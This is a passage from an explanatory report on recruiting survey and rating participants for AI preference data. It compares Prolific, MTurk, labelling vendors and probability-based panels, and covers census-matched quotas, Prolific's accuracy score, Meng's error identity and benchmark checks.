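| Perceptions | 30 | 11 | 5 |
| Beliefs | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| All questions | 29 | 17 | 13 |

The table gives the average distance from Pew's answers in percentage points. The middle column covers only MTurk workers who were under 50 or had some college education, and who gave an acceptable definition of "digital privacy" in their own words. On MTurk, 39% of responses failed this test because they were irrelevant, made no sense or looked copied, compared with fewer than 1% on Prolific. Other checks did not detect the problem. Nobody failed the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, and MTurk workers did slightly better than Prolific's members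 on a question that told them which answer to select.

The Prolific samples' answers were close to Pew's on beliefs, perceptions and experiences, although many of the small differences were statistically significant. They matched Pew much less closely on knowledge and social media use. Prolific participants were more likely than the public to answer factual questions correctly, while MTurk workers were more likely to answer them incorrectly. The Prolific samples matched Pew on Facebook use, but their shares using Instagram, Twitter and other social networks were 25 to 54 percentage points higher.

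Pew collected its answers in June 2019, almost three years before the others. Part of the gap in social media use may therefore reflect real change over that period, which included the pandemic. The comparison between MTurk and Prolific does not have this problem, because both surveys ran in the same month.

How far the result applies to preference data depends on what shapes people's choices between chatbot responses. A Prolific sample's choices may be close to the public's if they resemble beliefs about privacy, but could differ considerably if they depend on technical knowledge or time spent online. Ratings of a chatbot's privacy advice might depend on both beliefs and knowledge, since someone who already knows what a cookie is may prefer a shorter explanation.

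Matching the Prolific sample on age and ethnicity as well as sex made little difference. The average distance was 13 points for the representative sample and 14 for the gender-balanced one, even though 45% of the gender-balanced sample were under 30, compared with 20% of US adults. Just over half of each sample were university graduates, compared with 30% of the public. The representative sample took 49 hours to fill, compared with two and a half hours for the gender-balanced one.

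Tang and colleagues also used Prolific's filters to find members of two small groups, and in eight days received responses from 197 transgender people and 79 Indigenous people. Even a random sample of 79 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Labelling vendors and selection for skill

The Decoder reports that AI laboratories now tend to rely on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, whose vetted experts can handle difficult cases. Vendors recruit workers to suit a customer's task and assign the work to those who qualify. The customer can specify the workers' languages, countries and expertise, but may learn little else about them unless the contract requires it.

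Selecting raters for skill makes sense when a task has a right answer. A developer who wants to know whether a program works or a drug dose is safe needs competent raters, and a representative sample of the public would mostly give worse answers. Consistency between raters is also useful for these tasks, because two experts who disagree about whether a dose is safe cannot both be right.

Screening tests become a problem when vendors or their customers apply them to matters of taste. OpenAI chose the contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, including on which responses were better. Where people reasonably disagree, a test like this removes those who don't share the researchers' view.

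A screening test can greatly change the preferences of a workforce even if it looks lenient. Suppose half of all applicants choose direct answers 80% of the time and the other half choose them 40% of the time, so that applicants overall choose them 60% of the time. The vendor gives each applicant ten comparisons, treats the direct answer as correct in all of them and requires a score of at least seven. About 88% of the first group pass, but only 5% of the second. The first group then makes up 94% of the workforce, and the workforce chooses the direct answer 78% of the time. The customer may take the agreement among these raters as a sign of good data.

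Researchers can create the same problem on a marketplace. By April 2026, Prolific offered over 13,000 participants who had passed its assessment for evaluating AI, and verified specialists in fields such as finance and law. Restricting a study to the first group may produce more careful comparisons, but they will come from people Prolific selected for their skill at the task. Vendors could recruit for representation if a customer asked them to fill demographic quotas and keep raters who disagree. The customer would then need quality tests based on clear mistakes, such as preferring an answer that ignores the question.

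### Matching the source to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what a country's adults prefer | Probability-based panel | Small, usually limited to one country and poorly suited to long tasks |
| Collecting long conversations from varied people | Research marketplace with quotas | Too many frequent, technically knowledgeable users |
| Reaching countries that marketplaces barely cover | Survey panel or exchange | Recruitment and identity checks differ between suppliers |
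| Judging code, medical advice or other specialist work | Labelling vendor or verified specialists | Raters do not represent the public |
| Learning what a product's users prefer | Random sample of the product's accounts | Leaves out everyone who does not use it |
| Repeating a study first run on MTurk | Research marketplace, with full records of the new sample | Cannot separate the effect of the platform from change over time |

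## Setting quotas to match a census

By default, an online marketplace gives a study's places to whoever claims them first. Quota sampling lets researchers control the makeup of the sample. They choose a few characteristics, look up each group's share of the target population and multiply it by the planned sample size. If women make up 51% of adults, a sample of 1,000 has 510 places for women. Once a group's places are full, the platform turns away anyone else from that group. If the shares come from a census, the sample is called census-matched.

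Brown and colleagues advise setting quotas on characteristics that are likely to influence the answers and have reliable population figures. They don't recommend an ideal number of quotas. Adding more usually brings the sample closer to the population, but eventually people with uncommon combinations of characteristics become impossible to find. In practice, the company supplying the sample often chooses the quotas. Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* reports that most panel companies set them on some combination of age, gender and region.

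### How Prolific allocates places

Prolific offers census-matched samples, which it calls representative samples, only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Each sample needs at least 300 participants. The standard version divides adults by sex, five age bands (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, and 55 or over) and five ethnic groups (White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other). Each of the 50 combinations, such as Black women aged 25 to 34, is a cell with its own quota.

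According to Prolific, the allocation has three steps. Each cell first receives one place. Prolific then distributes the remaining places in proportion to each cell's share of the national population. Finally, it rounds fractions up or down so that the total equals the number of places the researcher ordered. Before rounding, a cell that holds a share $p$ of the population therefore receives this many places in a sample of $n$ people:

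$$1+p(n-50)$$

| Cell's share of the population | Places when n = 300 | Share of that sample | Places when n = 3,000 | Share of that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 21 | 7.0% | 237 | 7.9% |
| 2% | 6 | 2.0% | 60 | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 1 or 2 | 0.3% to 0.7% | 7 | 0.2% |

These figures are calculated from Prolific's published description, not counted from real samples. Cells with less than 2% of the population get more than their share, and larger cells get less. The effect shrinks as the sample grows, because the 50 guaranteed places are a sixth of a sample of 300 but only a sixtieth of a sample of 3,000.

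In small samples, the guaranteed places can distort the proportions. Each ethnic group covers ten cells, so it starts with ten places. A group with 80% of the population would receive 10 + 200 = 210 of 300 places, or 70%, while a group with 1% would receive 12 or 13, or about 4%. The distortion is much smaller if Prolific counts the first place towards a cell's proportional share instead of adding it on top. Researchers can count the groups themselves, because the data they download from Prolific includes the relevant characteristics.

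The categories also limit what the quotas can control. The ethnic categories follow recommendations from the UK's Office for National Statistics, even in American samples, so they include no Hispanic group. A sample could fill every American quota and still have far too few Hispanic participants. The top age band has no upper limit, so people in their late fifties could fill it entirely.

Within each cell, recruitment is still mainly first come, first served, which favours the people who use Prolific most. Researchers can't correct this with Prolific's filters, because Prolific disables most of them for representative samples. They can still exclude specific individuals and people who took part in their earlier studies. They can also screen people inside the study, but the sample then represents, at best, the part of the public that would pass the same screening.

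### Political and regional versions

Two other versions keep age and sex but replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region.

| Version | Groups added to age and sex | Cells | Permitted sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, UK | 5 ethnic groups | 50 | 300–5,000 |
| Standard, US | 5 ethnic groups | 50 | 300–4,500 |
| Political, UK | 7 political groups | 70 | 300–3,500 |
| Political, US | 3 political groups | 30 | 300–8,000 |
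| Regional, UK | 12 regions | 120 | 300–9,000 |
| Regional, US | 4 regions | 40 | 300–3,500 |

The American political groups are Republican, Democrat and Independent. The British ones are Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, SNP, Reform and Other. Other includes people who don't know how they would vote or don't plan to. A fourth version, for the United States only, combines politics with ethnicity and is limited to just 1,200 people. Prolific says the limits can change and that it sets them so it can reliably fill every group.

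The political quotas rest on weaker data than the standard ones. Censuses don't ask about party support, so Prolific takes the American figures from Statista's 2023 data and the British ones from YouGov's 2024 data. Party support can change a lot in two years. The quotas also depend on how Prolific combines these figures with the age and sex proportions, which come from a separate source. If it multiplies them, the quotas assume that each party is equally popular among the young and the old.

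In the British regional version, guaranteed places take up 120 of the minimum sample of 300. A region with 3% of the population would receive about 15 places, or 5% of the sample. A much larger sample would give better regional balance.

### Unfilled places and the accuracy score

Prolific expects a representative sample to fill in two to four days. Most are at least 90% full after 48 hours, and researchers can then choose what Prolific calls reallocation, which removes the age requirement from every unfilled place. For example, two places for Asian women in one age band become open to Asian women of any age. Prolific may also move some places to another sex or ethnic group if that keeps the whole sample closer to the population. Researchers cannot undo reallocation or add places afterwards.

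Age is a difficult requirement to drop for preference data because it divided people's rankings of chatbots the most of the three characteristics that Petrova and colleagues compared. Older people also found the models harder to tell apart. Participants aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34. If younger people take places meant for older ones, the ranking may shift towards the models younger people prefer, and the models may seem easier to tell apart than the public would find them.

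Prolific offers a way to calculate a finished sample's "accuracy". Each participant in a standard sample has three requirements to meet: the age, sex and ethnicity of the place they filled. The score is the percentage of all these requirements that participants met. In Prolific's example of 1,000 people, 900 meet all three, 80 meet two and 20 meet one:

$$\frac{900\times3+80\times2+20\times1}{1000\times3}=\frac{2880}{3000}=96\%$$

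The score measures how well Prolific filled the quotas it set, and participants' answers don't affect it. The panel in the invented town would score 100% on age and sex, even though it overstates support for the direct answer by 20 percentage points.

The score is a lenient measure even of demographics. Prolific says most samples reach 95% or more after reallocation, but the scoring method makes this almost automatic. If 90% of places fill normally and the rest lose only their age requirement, the score cannot fall below 96.7%. A sample in which every participant had the wrong age would still score 67%.

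A sample can also have a high accuracy score despite a large shortfall in one group. Suppose that the quotas in Prolific's example reserved 350 places for people aged 55 or over, and that all 100 misfilled places were among them. The sample would then contain 250 older people, 29% fewer than planned, but its accuracy would still be 96%. Researchers can show readers such gaps by reporting the planned and actual number of people in each group.

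### Separate and combined quotas

Prolific uses interlocking quotas, which set targets for combinations of characteristics. Many samples use a separate quota for each characteristic instead. *How to Gather Demographically-Representative Samples in Online Studies* (Moss and Litman, 2018) describes a census template on CloudResearch's Prime Panels that sets separate targets for age, gender, ethnicity and Hispanic origin.

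A sample can fill every separate quota and still get the combinations of traits, such as age and sex, badly wrong. Brown and colleagues give the extreme case, a sample whose younger members are all women and whose older members are all men. In the milder, invented example below, half the population is female and half is under 45, and the researchers set one pair of quotas for sex and another for age.

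| Group | People needed per 100 | People recruited |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 25 | 45 |
| Men under 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Women 45 and over | 25 | 5 |
| Men 45 and over | 25 | 45 |
| **All women** | **50** | **50** |
| **All men** | **50** | **50** |
| **All under 45** | **50** | **50** |
| **All 45 and over** | **50** | **50** |

A sample can end up like this because of the order in which people join. Suppose younger women are the panel's most active members, as they were on Prolific after the TikTok video of 2021. They quickly take 45 places, while five younger men and five older women also join. The quotas for women and for people under 45 are now both full, so the study must fill its last 45 places with older men.

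Whether this biases the overall result depends on whether the effect of age on preferences differs between men and women. Suppose that 70% of younger women, 60% of younger men, 50% of older women and 40% of older men prefer a direct answer. Being younger then adds 20 points for both sexes, and being female adds 10 points at both ages. The errors cancel, so the figure is 55% in both the population and the sample. Now suppose that 40% of younger women and older men prefer the direct answer, and 60% of younger men and older women do. The errors no longer cancel, and half of the population prefers the direct answer but only 42% of the sample does. In both cases, the sample has only five younger men, too few to describe.

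Combined quotas prevent these gaps, but narrow combinations can leave too few eligible people, raise the cost per interview and lengthen the study, according to Cint's *Understanding interlocked quotas in profiles* (2025). Cint's *Interlocked quotas vs control quotas vs balanced fill* describes two other measures. A researcher can fix the number for one important combination and leave the rest free, which takes less time and money. A researcher can also slow recruitment to the pace of the hardest group to fill, which keeps the easier groups from using up the places early but can make the study longer and more expensive.

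Petrova and colleagues also kept their groups separate. They recruited for ten American groups and twelve British ones, and a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could take part once for each of the three groups she belonged to. Recruiting for every combination of age, ethnicity and politics would have required 36 groups in the United States and 60 in Britain. Their statistical model estimates how far each group departs from the average, then adds up the adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics. This separates the influence of age from that of politics, even if the older participants are disproportionately Conservative. But the model has no term for combinations, so its estimates will not show a preference that young Black Americans hold if neither young people nor Black people hold it in general.

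### What PRISM found when it checked

Kirk and colleagues ordered 300 places in each of Prolific's two national samples for PRISM, then compared the people they got with census figures. Their recruitment records show 341 approved participants in the British study and 386 in the American one. The totals exceeded 300 because the cyberattacks on the website disconnected some participants, who returned to finish after Prolific had given their places to others with the same demographics.

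The researchers first removed anyone who had withheld demographic details or had not completed a balanced set of conversations. They also removed non-binary participants, because the census figures had no matching category. This left about 283 people in Britain and 297 in the United States. The researchers then calculated the share of people in each combination of age, gender and ethnicity, and compared these shares with the census.

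The British sample matched the census fairly closely, although it had too few White people aged 65 and over and too many aged 55 to 64. Prolific's current age bands would not show this problem because both groups now fall in the same band. The American sample had too many White and middle-aged people and too few in an "Other" group that included Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants.

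Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. Besides the disruption from the cyberattacks, they note that Prolific reassigns places that take too long to fill to other groups, as can happen with places for people over 65. They also say Prolific did not match combinations of characteristics to the census, though its help pages now describe quotas on these combinations. Prolific updated its age bands and population proportions in February 2024, two months after PRISM finished collecting data, but it is unclear whether its method changed too.

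The researchers then tried to repair the samples by removing people. They calculated how many participants each combination should have in a sample of 300 and drew that number at random where they had enough. Where they had too few, they kept everyone.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approved participants | 341 | 386 |
| Eligible for the census comparison | about 283 | 297 |
| Left after rebalancing | 243 | 230 |
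| Lost in rebalancing | about 14% | 23% |

This improved the match, but differences of up to about 7 percentage points remained. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American sample still had too many White participants and too few in the "Other" group. PRISM had no Asian women aged 45 to 54, and removing other participants could not fill that gap. The census proportions also called for 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24 in a sample of 300, so no sample of that size could match them exactly.

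Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off in which each person they removed improved the match on age, gender and ethnicity but left a smaller sample to represent everything else. If a sample has only a few religious conservatives or people without qualifications, losing two or three of them by chance matters. Overall precision fell modestly. For an evenly split preference, the margin of error for a random sample rises from 5.7 points with 297 people to 6.5 with 230. Statistical weights can adjust the balance without discarding anyone, although they also reduce precision.

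Counting losses at every stage, only 60% of PRISM's approved American participants remained in the rebalanced sample. At that rate, a similar study that needs a final sample of 300 would have to recruit about 500 people.

### What the quotas leave out

Standard quotas do not cover education, income, religion or experience with AI, any of which could affect what people want from a chatbot. Prolific says it plans to add education and socio-economic status. Experience with AI may matter most for preference data, and it seems to vary widely between samples. In late 2023, 77% of PRISM's participants worldwide had used a language model directly, through a service such as ChatGPT. More than two years later, Pew's survey found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, but the gap is large, and matching on age, sex and ethnicity would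 not necessarily close it.

One remedy is to add quotas for more characteristics. Each new characteristic adds its groups to the total when quotas are separate, but multiplies the number of cells when they are combined, because every existing cell has to be split by group. The table is based on three levels of education, four of income, five religious groups and three levels of AI use.

| Characteristics | Separate quotas | Combined cells | Average places per cell in a sample of 1,000 |
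|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and ethnicity | 12 | 50 | 20 |
| Education added | 15 | 150 | 6.7 |
| Income added | 19 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Religion added | 24 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| AI use added | 27 | 9,000 | 0.1 |

Most cells would be empty by the fourth row. Cell sizes also vary widely around the average, since some combinations are common and others barely exist. Researchers also need a population figure for every cell. A census may supply one for education by age and sex, but not for AI use. A survey could, but AI use is changing so fast that the quota might be out of date before the study ended.

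Prolific also lets researchers set their own quotas. Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?* gives a limit of 75 cells, so even the second row of the table has too many. According to Prolific, these quotas work only on characteristics with a fixed list of answers, not on ranges such as age bands. A researcher could run a separate study for each age band and set quotas for sex and education within it, if Prolific supports quotas on its education question.

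Some panel companies don't use cells. In one method that Pew describes, the company draws a set of people from a large, high-quality survey that used random selection, then searches its own panel for someone who closely resembles each of them on many characteristics at once. Another method gives every panel member a score for how likely someone with their profile is to appear in such a survey, and sets quotas on ranges of the score. Both methods can account for education and income without creating thousands of cells, but they still depend on who has joined the panel. If the survey includes a retired farmer who left school at 15 and nobody on the panel resembles him, the company must accept a poor match or leave the place empty.

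## Checking a matched sample against the population

A census-matched sample can fill every quota and still misestimate the share of people who would prefer one chatbot answer to another. Quotas reduce this error only to the extent that the quota characteristics explain why participants' preferences differ from those of people who don't take part.

### What matching removes and what it leaves

Suppose half of a country's adults are under 45. A panel's members are younger overall, and at every age they like direct answers more than other people of that age do.

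| | Share of the country | Share of the panel | Prefer direct, country | Prefer direct, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 66% |
| 45 and over | 50% | 25% | 40% | 46% |

In the country, 50% prefer the direct answer. A sample that mirrors the panel gives 61% (0.75 × 66% + 0.25 × 46%), and one with age quotas gives 56%. The quotas remove the 5 points of error that arise because the panel is younger than the country, but not the 6 points that come from differences between members and non-members of the same age.

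Matching can also make a sample less accurate. If panel members liked direct answers 6 points less than other people of their age, the unmatched sample would show 49%, only a point from the truth, because this error would nearly cancel the error from the sample's age mix. Age quotas would remove only the age error, and the figure would fall to 44%.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far a sample's average can stray from the population's. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the error as a product of three terms:

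$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

The first term, $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part, coded 1 for people who did and 0 for people who didn't, and people's answers. It is zero if people who prefer the direct answer are as likely to take part as everyone else. The second term depends on the population size $N$ and the sample size $n$, and falls to zero when the whole population takes part. The third, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the answers. For a yes-or-no preference it is 0.5 when people split evenly and zero when they all agree.

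The formula comes from algebra and holds however people entered the sample, though it does assume that they answer truthfully. The gap between the sample and population averages equals the covariance of inclusion and answer, divided by the share of the population that took part. Writing the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations produces the three terms.

Take 1,500 people from a population of 260 million adults, roughly the size of the United States, who split evenly between two responses. If the correlation is 0.0001, the error is:

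$$0.0001\times\sqrt{\frac{260{,}000{,}000-1{,}500}{1{,}500}}\times0.5\approx0.0001\times416\times0.5\approx0.021$$

The error is about 2 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 577 people, so the roughly 900 participants beyond that number have added nothing to the accuracy of the estimate.

A correlation of 0.0001 should be judged against the maximum possible in this example, which is only 0.0024 because so few people take part. At a correlation of 0.0001, 6.0 in every million people who prefer the direct answer take part, compared with 5.5 in every million of the others, so the first group is about 9% more likely to join. A 20-point error like the one in the invented town would require a correlation of just under 0.001, and the estimate from the 1,500 participants would then be about as accurate as one from a random sample of about six people.

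Recruiting more people from the same panel doesn't reduce the error if the 9% difference persists. With 15,000 participants, the second term of the formula shrinks, but the correlation rises to match, so the error stays at 2 points. The usual margin of error falls from 2.5 points to 0.8, so the larger study would almost certainly report a range that excludes the true value.

His example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

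Meng also shows that, for a given correlation, a panel's error relative to a random sample's grows with the square root of the population size. But the same correlation describes different behaviour in countries of different sizes, so this does not mean that panels work better in small countries. In a country of 4 million adults, a correlation of 0.0001 in a sample of 1,500 means that people who like direct answers are 1% more likely to join. If they were 9% more likely, as in the American example, the error would again be 2 points.

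The identity also applies inside each quota cell. The error of a perfectly matched sample is the average of the errors within its cells, weighted by each cell's share of the population. Researchers can't calculate the correlation in any cell from their own data, because everyone in the data took part, so they need figures from outside the sample to estimate the bias.

### The same AI survey on Prolific and on other panels

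For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey to two matched samples of American adults in November and December 2024. The survey was the third wave of AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run since 2021. One sample had 1,510 people from Prolific, recruited through its "representative sample" option. The other had 1,099 people from Ipsos's i-Say panel and partners including Dynata and Disqo, matched on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

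The two samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the survey's items. Among people with an opinion, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific participants expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. Fewer of them believed that sentient AI already exists (11% compared with 17%), but more thought it possible (41% compared with 35%).

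The 82% figure counts detectable differences, which can be small. With samples of this size, a gap of about 4 points is detectable on an evenly split question. The 9-point gap on the ban is more than twice that.

| | Census estimate | Ipsos and partner panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 29% | 28% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Did not finish high school | about 11% | 10% | 1% |
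| Bachelor's degree or higher | about 32% | 39% | 51% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | | 29% | 64% |
| Works with AI | | 19% | 31% |

Prolific's sample was close to the census on age, the only one of the three measures with a quota, but far from it on education and income. It also leaned more liberal than the Ipsos sample. In the Ipsos sample, 48% had none of the AI experiences listed in the survey, compared with 16% in Prolific's. The published census shares for education add up to only 78%, probably because the total includes children, so the table shows them rescaled to adults.

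These differences may explain the gap in attitudes. If Prolific's participants think differently about AI because they are more educated or use it more, extra quotas or weights could correct the results. Pauketat and colleagues tested this explanation with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into the part that their measured characteristics predict, given how each characteristic relates to the answer, and the remainder.

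The Ipsos sample averaged 2.94 on moral concern, and the Prolific sample averaged 2.51. Measured characteristics explained only 4.3% of this gap, and 7.6% of the gap in caution about developing sentient AI. On the other four attitudes, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed. For example, the Ipsos sample attributed more mental capacity to AI, scoring 45.6 points to the Prolific sample's 40.6. Based on the measured characteristics, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, so the unexplained gap was about 7 points rather than 5.

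Exposure to AI in news, films and other media was no more reliable an explanation. It accounted for 39% of the gap in perceived threat and 22% of the gap in caution, but for the other four attitudes it predicted a gap in the opposite direction. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that recruiting only Prolific members with little exposure to AI would not reproduce the Ipsos results. Some of their more extreme percentages come from small gaps, such as −120% of a gap of 0.19 points. The unexplained part could reflect unmeasured traits, combinations of traits, or differences in how carefully people on each panel answer.

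The Ipsos sample is an imperfect benchmark. Pauketat and colleagues call it nationally representative, but its members also came from online panels, and it had higher shares of graduates and high earners than the census. The AIMS study did not use KnowledgePanel, the probability-based panel of about 60,000 people that Ipsos also runs. Ipsos (2026) cites research that found KnowledgePanel differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average. In a later online comment, Pauketat said that different online samples might have further unknown biases and declined to favour either one.

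In 2024, 64% of the Prolific sample reported having had a conversation with an AI. Pew's February 2026 survey put ChatGPT use at 44% of American adults. The questions differ, but use has been rising, so Prolific's figure was probably too high for the country in 2024. On the ban on sentient AI, the 9-point gap shows that at least one matched sample was wrong, but it is unclear which because no comparable outside figure exists.

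### A matched sample with more optimism about AI

A second Prolific study found a similar pattern. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 600 Americans to help set objectives for how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. They matched participants to the adult population on gender, age and political party, then compared the sample with outside figures on other characteristics.

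| | US adults | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 19% | 6% |
| Protestant | 46% | 31% |
| No religion | 24% | 34% |
| Household income above $150,000 | 22% | 9% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 10% | 29% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 51% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 19% |

The figures for excitement and concern among US adults come from a 2023 Pew survey. Taken at face value, they mean that an American who was more excited than concerned was about eight times as likely to be in the sample as one who was more concerned than excited. In the earlier example, a difference of only 9% in people's chances of taking part produced a 2-point error. Some of the gap between the sample and the Pew figures may have other causes, such as a change in opinion between the surveys or the effect of asking people about AI during a study about chatbots.

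In this sample, 25% of participants reported household incomes of at least $100,000, but only 6% of the AIMS participants from Prolific reported incomes that high. Both samples had too few high earners to match the population. Because both came from the same site, such a large difference suggests that the wording of the question played a part, perhaps because some people gave their personal income.

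A skewed sample does not always skew the answer. Konya and colleagues report that between 96% and 98% of participants supported each set of objectives, and that support was at least 92% within every group, including groups defined by excitement about AI. Apart from sampling error, changing the balance between excited and worried people therefore could not have pushed overall support below 92%. The skew would matter much more on questions where the two groups disagree, such as how strict a chatbot's safeguards should be.

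### Pew's test against known answers

The AIMS study could compare its samples' attitudes only with each other. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* checked three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks with known answers, covering work, health, voting and home life. Between 14 June and 21 July 2021, 29,937 American adults answered the same questionnaire, about 5,000 from each source. One opt-in sample came from an exchange, one from a single panel, and one from a blend of the two kinds of source.

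The opt-in samples were matched on more demographic traits than most preference datasets, with quotas for education and ethnicity as well as age and gender. Pew Research Center then weighted all six samples on a longer list of traits, including religion, party, volunteering and frequency of internet use. Even so, the opt-in samples' average error was about twice that of the probability-based panels.

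The averages hide large differences between questions. This table gives the average error on selected benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Household received food stamps | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| Worked in the previous year | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Number of cars | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Smoking | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Marital status | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Choice of candidate in 2020 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
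| US citizenship | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| COVID-19 vaccination | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Turnout in 2020 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The opt-in samples were more accurate than the probability-based panels on turnout and vaccination. All three probability-based panels overstated the share of people who were fully vaccinated by 5 to 9 points, perhaps because the keen voters who join panels are also more likely to get vaccinated. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, the panels' overall response rates were between 1.4% and 7%. Random recruitment therefore didn't make these panels unbiased, but they had large errors on far fewer questions than the opt-in samples did.

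Accuracy for the whole country is also a poor guide to accuracy within groups. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, Pew Research Center found that the opt-in samples' average error was 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 for those aged 65 and over. The probability-based panels' average error was 3.6 points for both young and Hispanic adults. The opt-in samples were least accurate for these two groups in this test, yet researchers often choose opt-in panels because they can supply many young or Hispanic participants cheaply.

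Pew attributes much of the error in opt-in samples to insincere participants, who tend to answer "yes" to everything and may also lie about their age or ethnicity. If they lie, a sample can fill its quota of young Hispanic adults with people who are neither young nor Hispanic. A sample can therefore miss a benchmark because participants gave false answers or because the panel recruited the wrong people, and quotas don't correct either problem.

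The study is a limited guide to today's preference data. Pew did not name the companies, and a marketplace such as Prolific, which checks identities, could perform differently from an exchange. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT, so none of the benchmarks concerned chatbots. More recent evidence still favours random recruitment. In a comparison that Gallup presented in 2026, 57% of members of its own probability-based panel passed every data-quality check, compared with 38% of opt-in participants. Mercer (2024), in *Online Panel Sample Quality*, reports that Pew could not replicate an opt-in sample's findings on abortion attitudes when it repeated the questions on its own panel.

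### When an opt-in sample is good enough

Opt-in samples are better suited to experiments than to describing the public. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different things and compare the groups' average responses. A bias that raises both groups' scores equally cancels out in the comparison.

Suppose researchers test whether adding sources to a chatbot's answers raises people's ratings. In the invented town, frequent chatbot users make up 40% of residents but 80% of the panel. If sources raise everyone's ratings by 10 points, the panel will show a 10-point effect, even though its ratings may be too high both with and without sources. If sources raise frequent users' ratings by 15 points and everyone else's by 5, the true average effect is 9 points, but the panel will show 13.

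*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* gave the same survey to samples from nine opt-in sources, including Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Weighting the samples recovered the average effects of experimental treatments, but not how those effects varied between kinds of people. The study also found that more representative samples tended to give less valid responses. This is another reason for caution about AIMS, since the sample that looks more like the country may contain more careless answers.

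Preference data can be experimental or descriptive. Randomly assigning two versions of a chatbot to different raters is an experiment, and an opt-in panel may estimate the average improvement well. The share of people who prefer one answer to another is a description of the public, even if researchers randomise the order of the answers, so the panel's bias directly affects the estimate. Experimental estimates can also be biased if groups respond differently, and Petrova and colleagues found that age groups on Prolific ranked the same models differently. Similarly, Pauketat and colleagues say that a persuasive message that works on Prolific may work less well on the public, which is more religious.

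### Adding benchmark questions to a study

Researchers can run a small version of Pew's test by adding a few questions whose answers they already know for the population. The questions should not repeat the quota characteristics, because the sample will match on those by design. They should also have a plausible link to what people want from AI. Pew's question on food stamps revealed serious problems in its samples, but would say less about which chatbot answers their members would choose. These are possible choices for an American sample:

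| Question | Share of US adults | Source of the figure | Possible link to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ChatGPT | 44% | Pew, February 2026 | Familiarity with chatbots' style and mistakes |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | Pew, 2023 | Views on safeguards and human-like behaviour |
| Has a bachelor's degree or higher | About 32% | Census Bureau estimates, 2023 | Preferred length and difficulty of answers |
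| Has no religion | 24% | Comparison figures in *Chain of Alignment* | Views on moral questions |

The figure on concern is three years old, so researchers starting a study now should look for a newer one. They should copy the original wording and answer options exactly, since changing either can change the result. They should also ask the questions before participants see any chatbot responses, because an hour of conversation with a chatbot could change how someone feels about AI.

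A small sample is a weak test. With 300 people, only gaps of about 6 points or more will stand out from chance. Asking many questions makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear by chance. Even a random sample has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten independent benchmarks by more than its margin of error. Researchers should choose the questions and decide what gap would concern them before they see the data, then report every result.

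If a gap appears, the next step is to check whether it affects the preference being measured. Suppose 64% of raters use ChatGPT, compared with 44% of the public, and 70% of users but only 50% of non-users prefer the direct answer. Then 62.8% of the sample would prefer it. With the public's mix of users and non-users, the figure would be 58.8%, so the gap in ChatGPT use would add 4 percentage points of error. If users and non-users had the same preferences, the gap would add no error. Weighting uses the same calculation to correct the data.

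Benchmarks can be wrong. When Pew Research Center compared six samples' answers about retirement accounts with the Current Population Survey, a large government survey, all six samples gave far higher figures. The researchers then found studies showing that the government survey badly undercounted these accounts, and switched to a more reliable source. When samples from very different panels all miss a benchmark in the same direction, the benchmark is worth checking.

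Failing a benchmark is stronger evidence about a sample than passing one, because a sample can match the population on one measure and miss on another. Pew's opt-in samples, for example, were accurate on the 2020 vote but far off on employment. Adjusting the AIMS samples for exposure to AI would not have removed their disagreement. The closest available benchmark for preferences themselves is still a probability-based panel's answers to some of the study's own comparisons.

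## Counting the people a panel cannot reach: those offline and those without English

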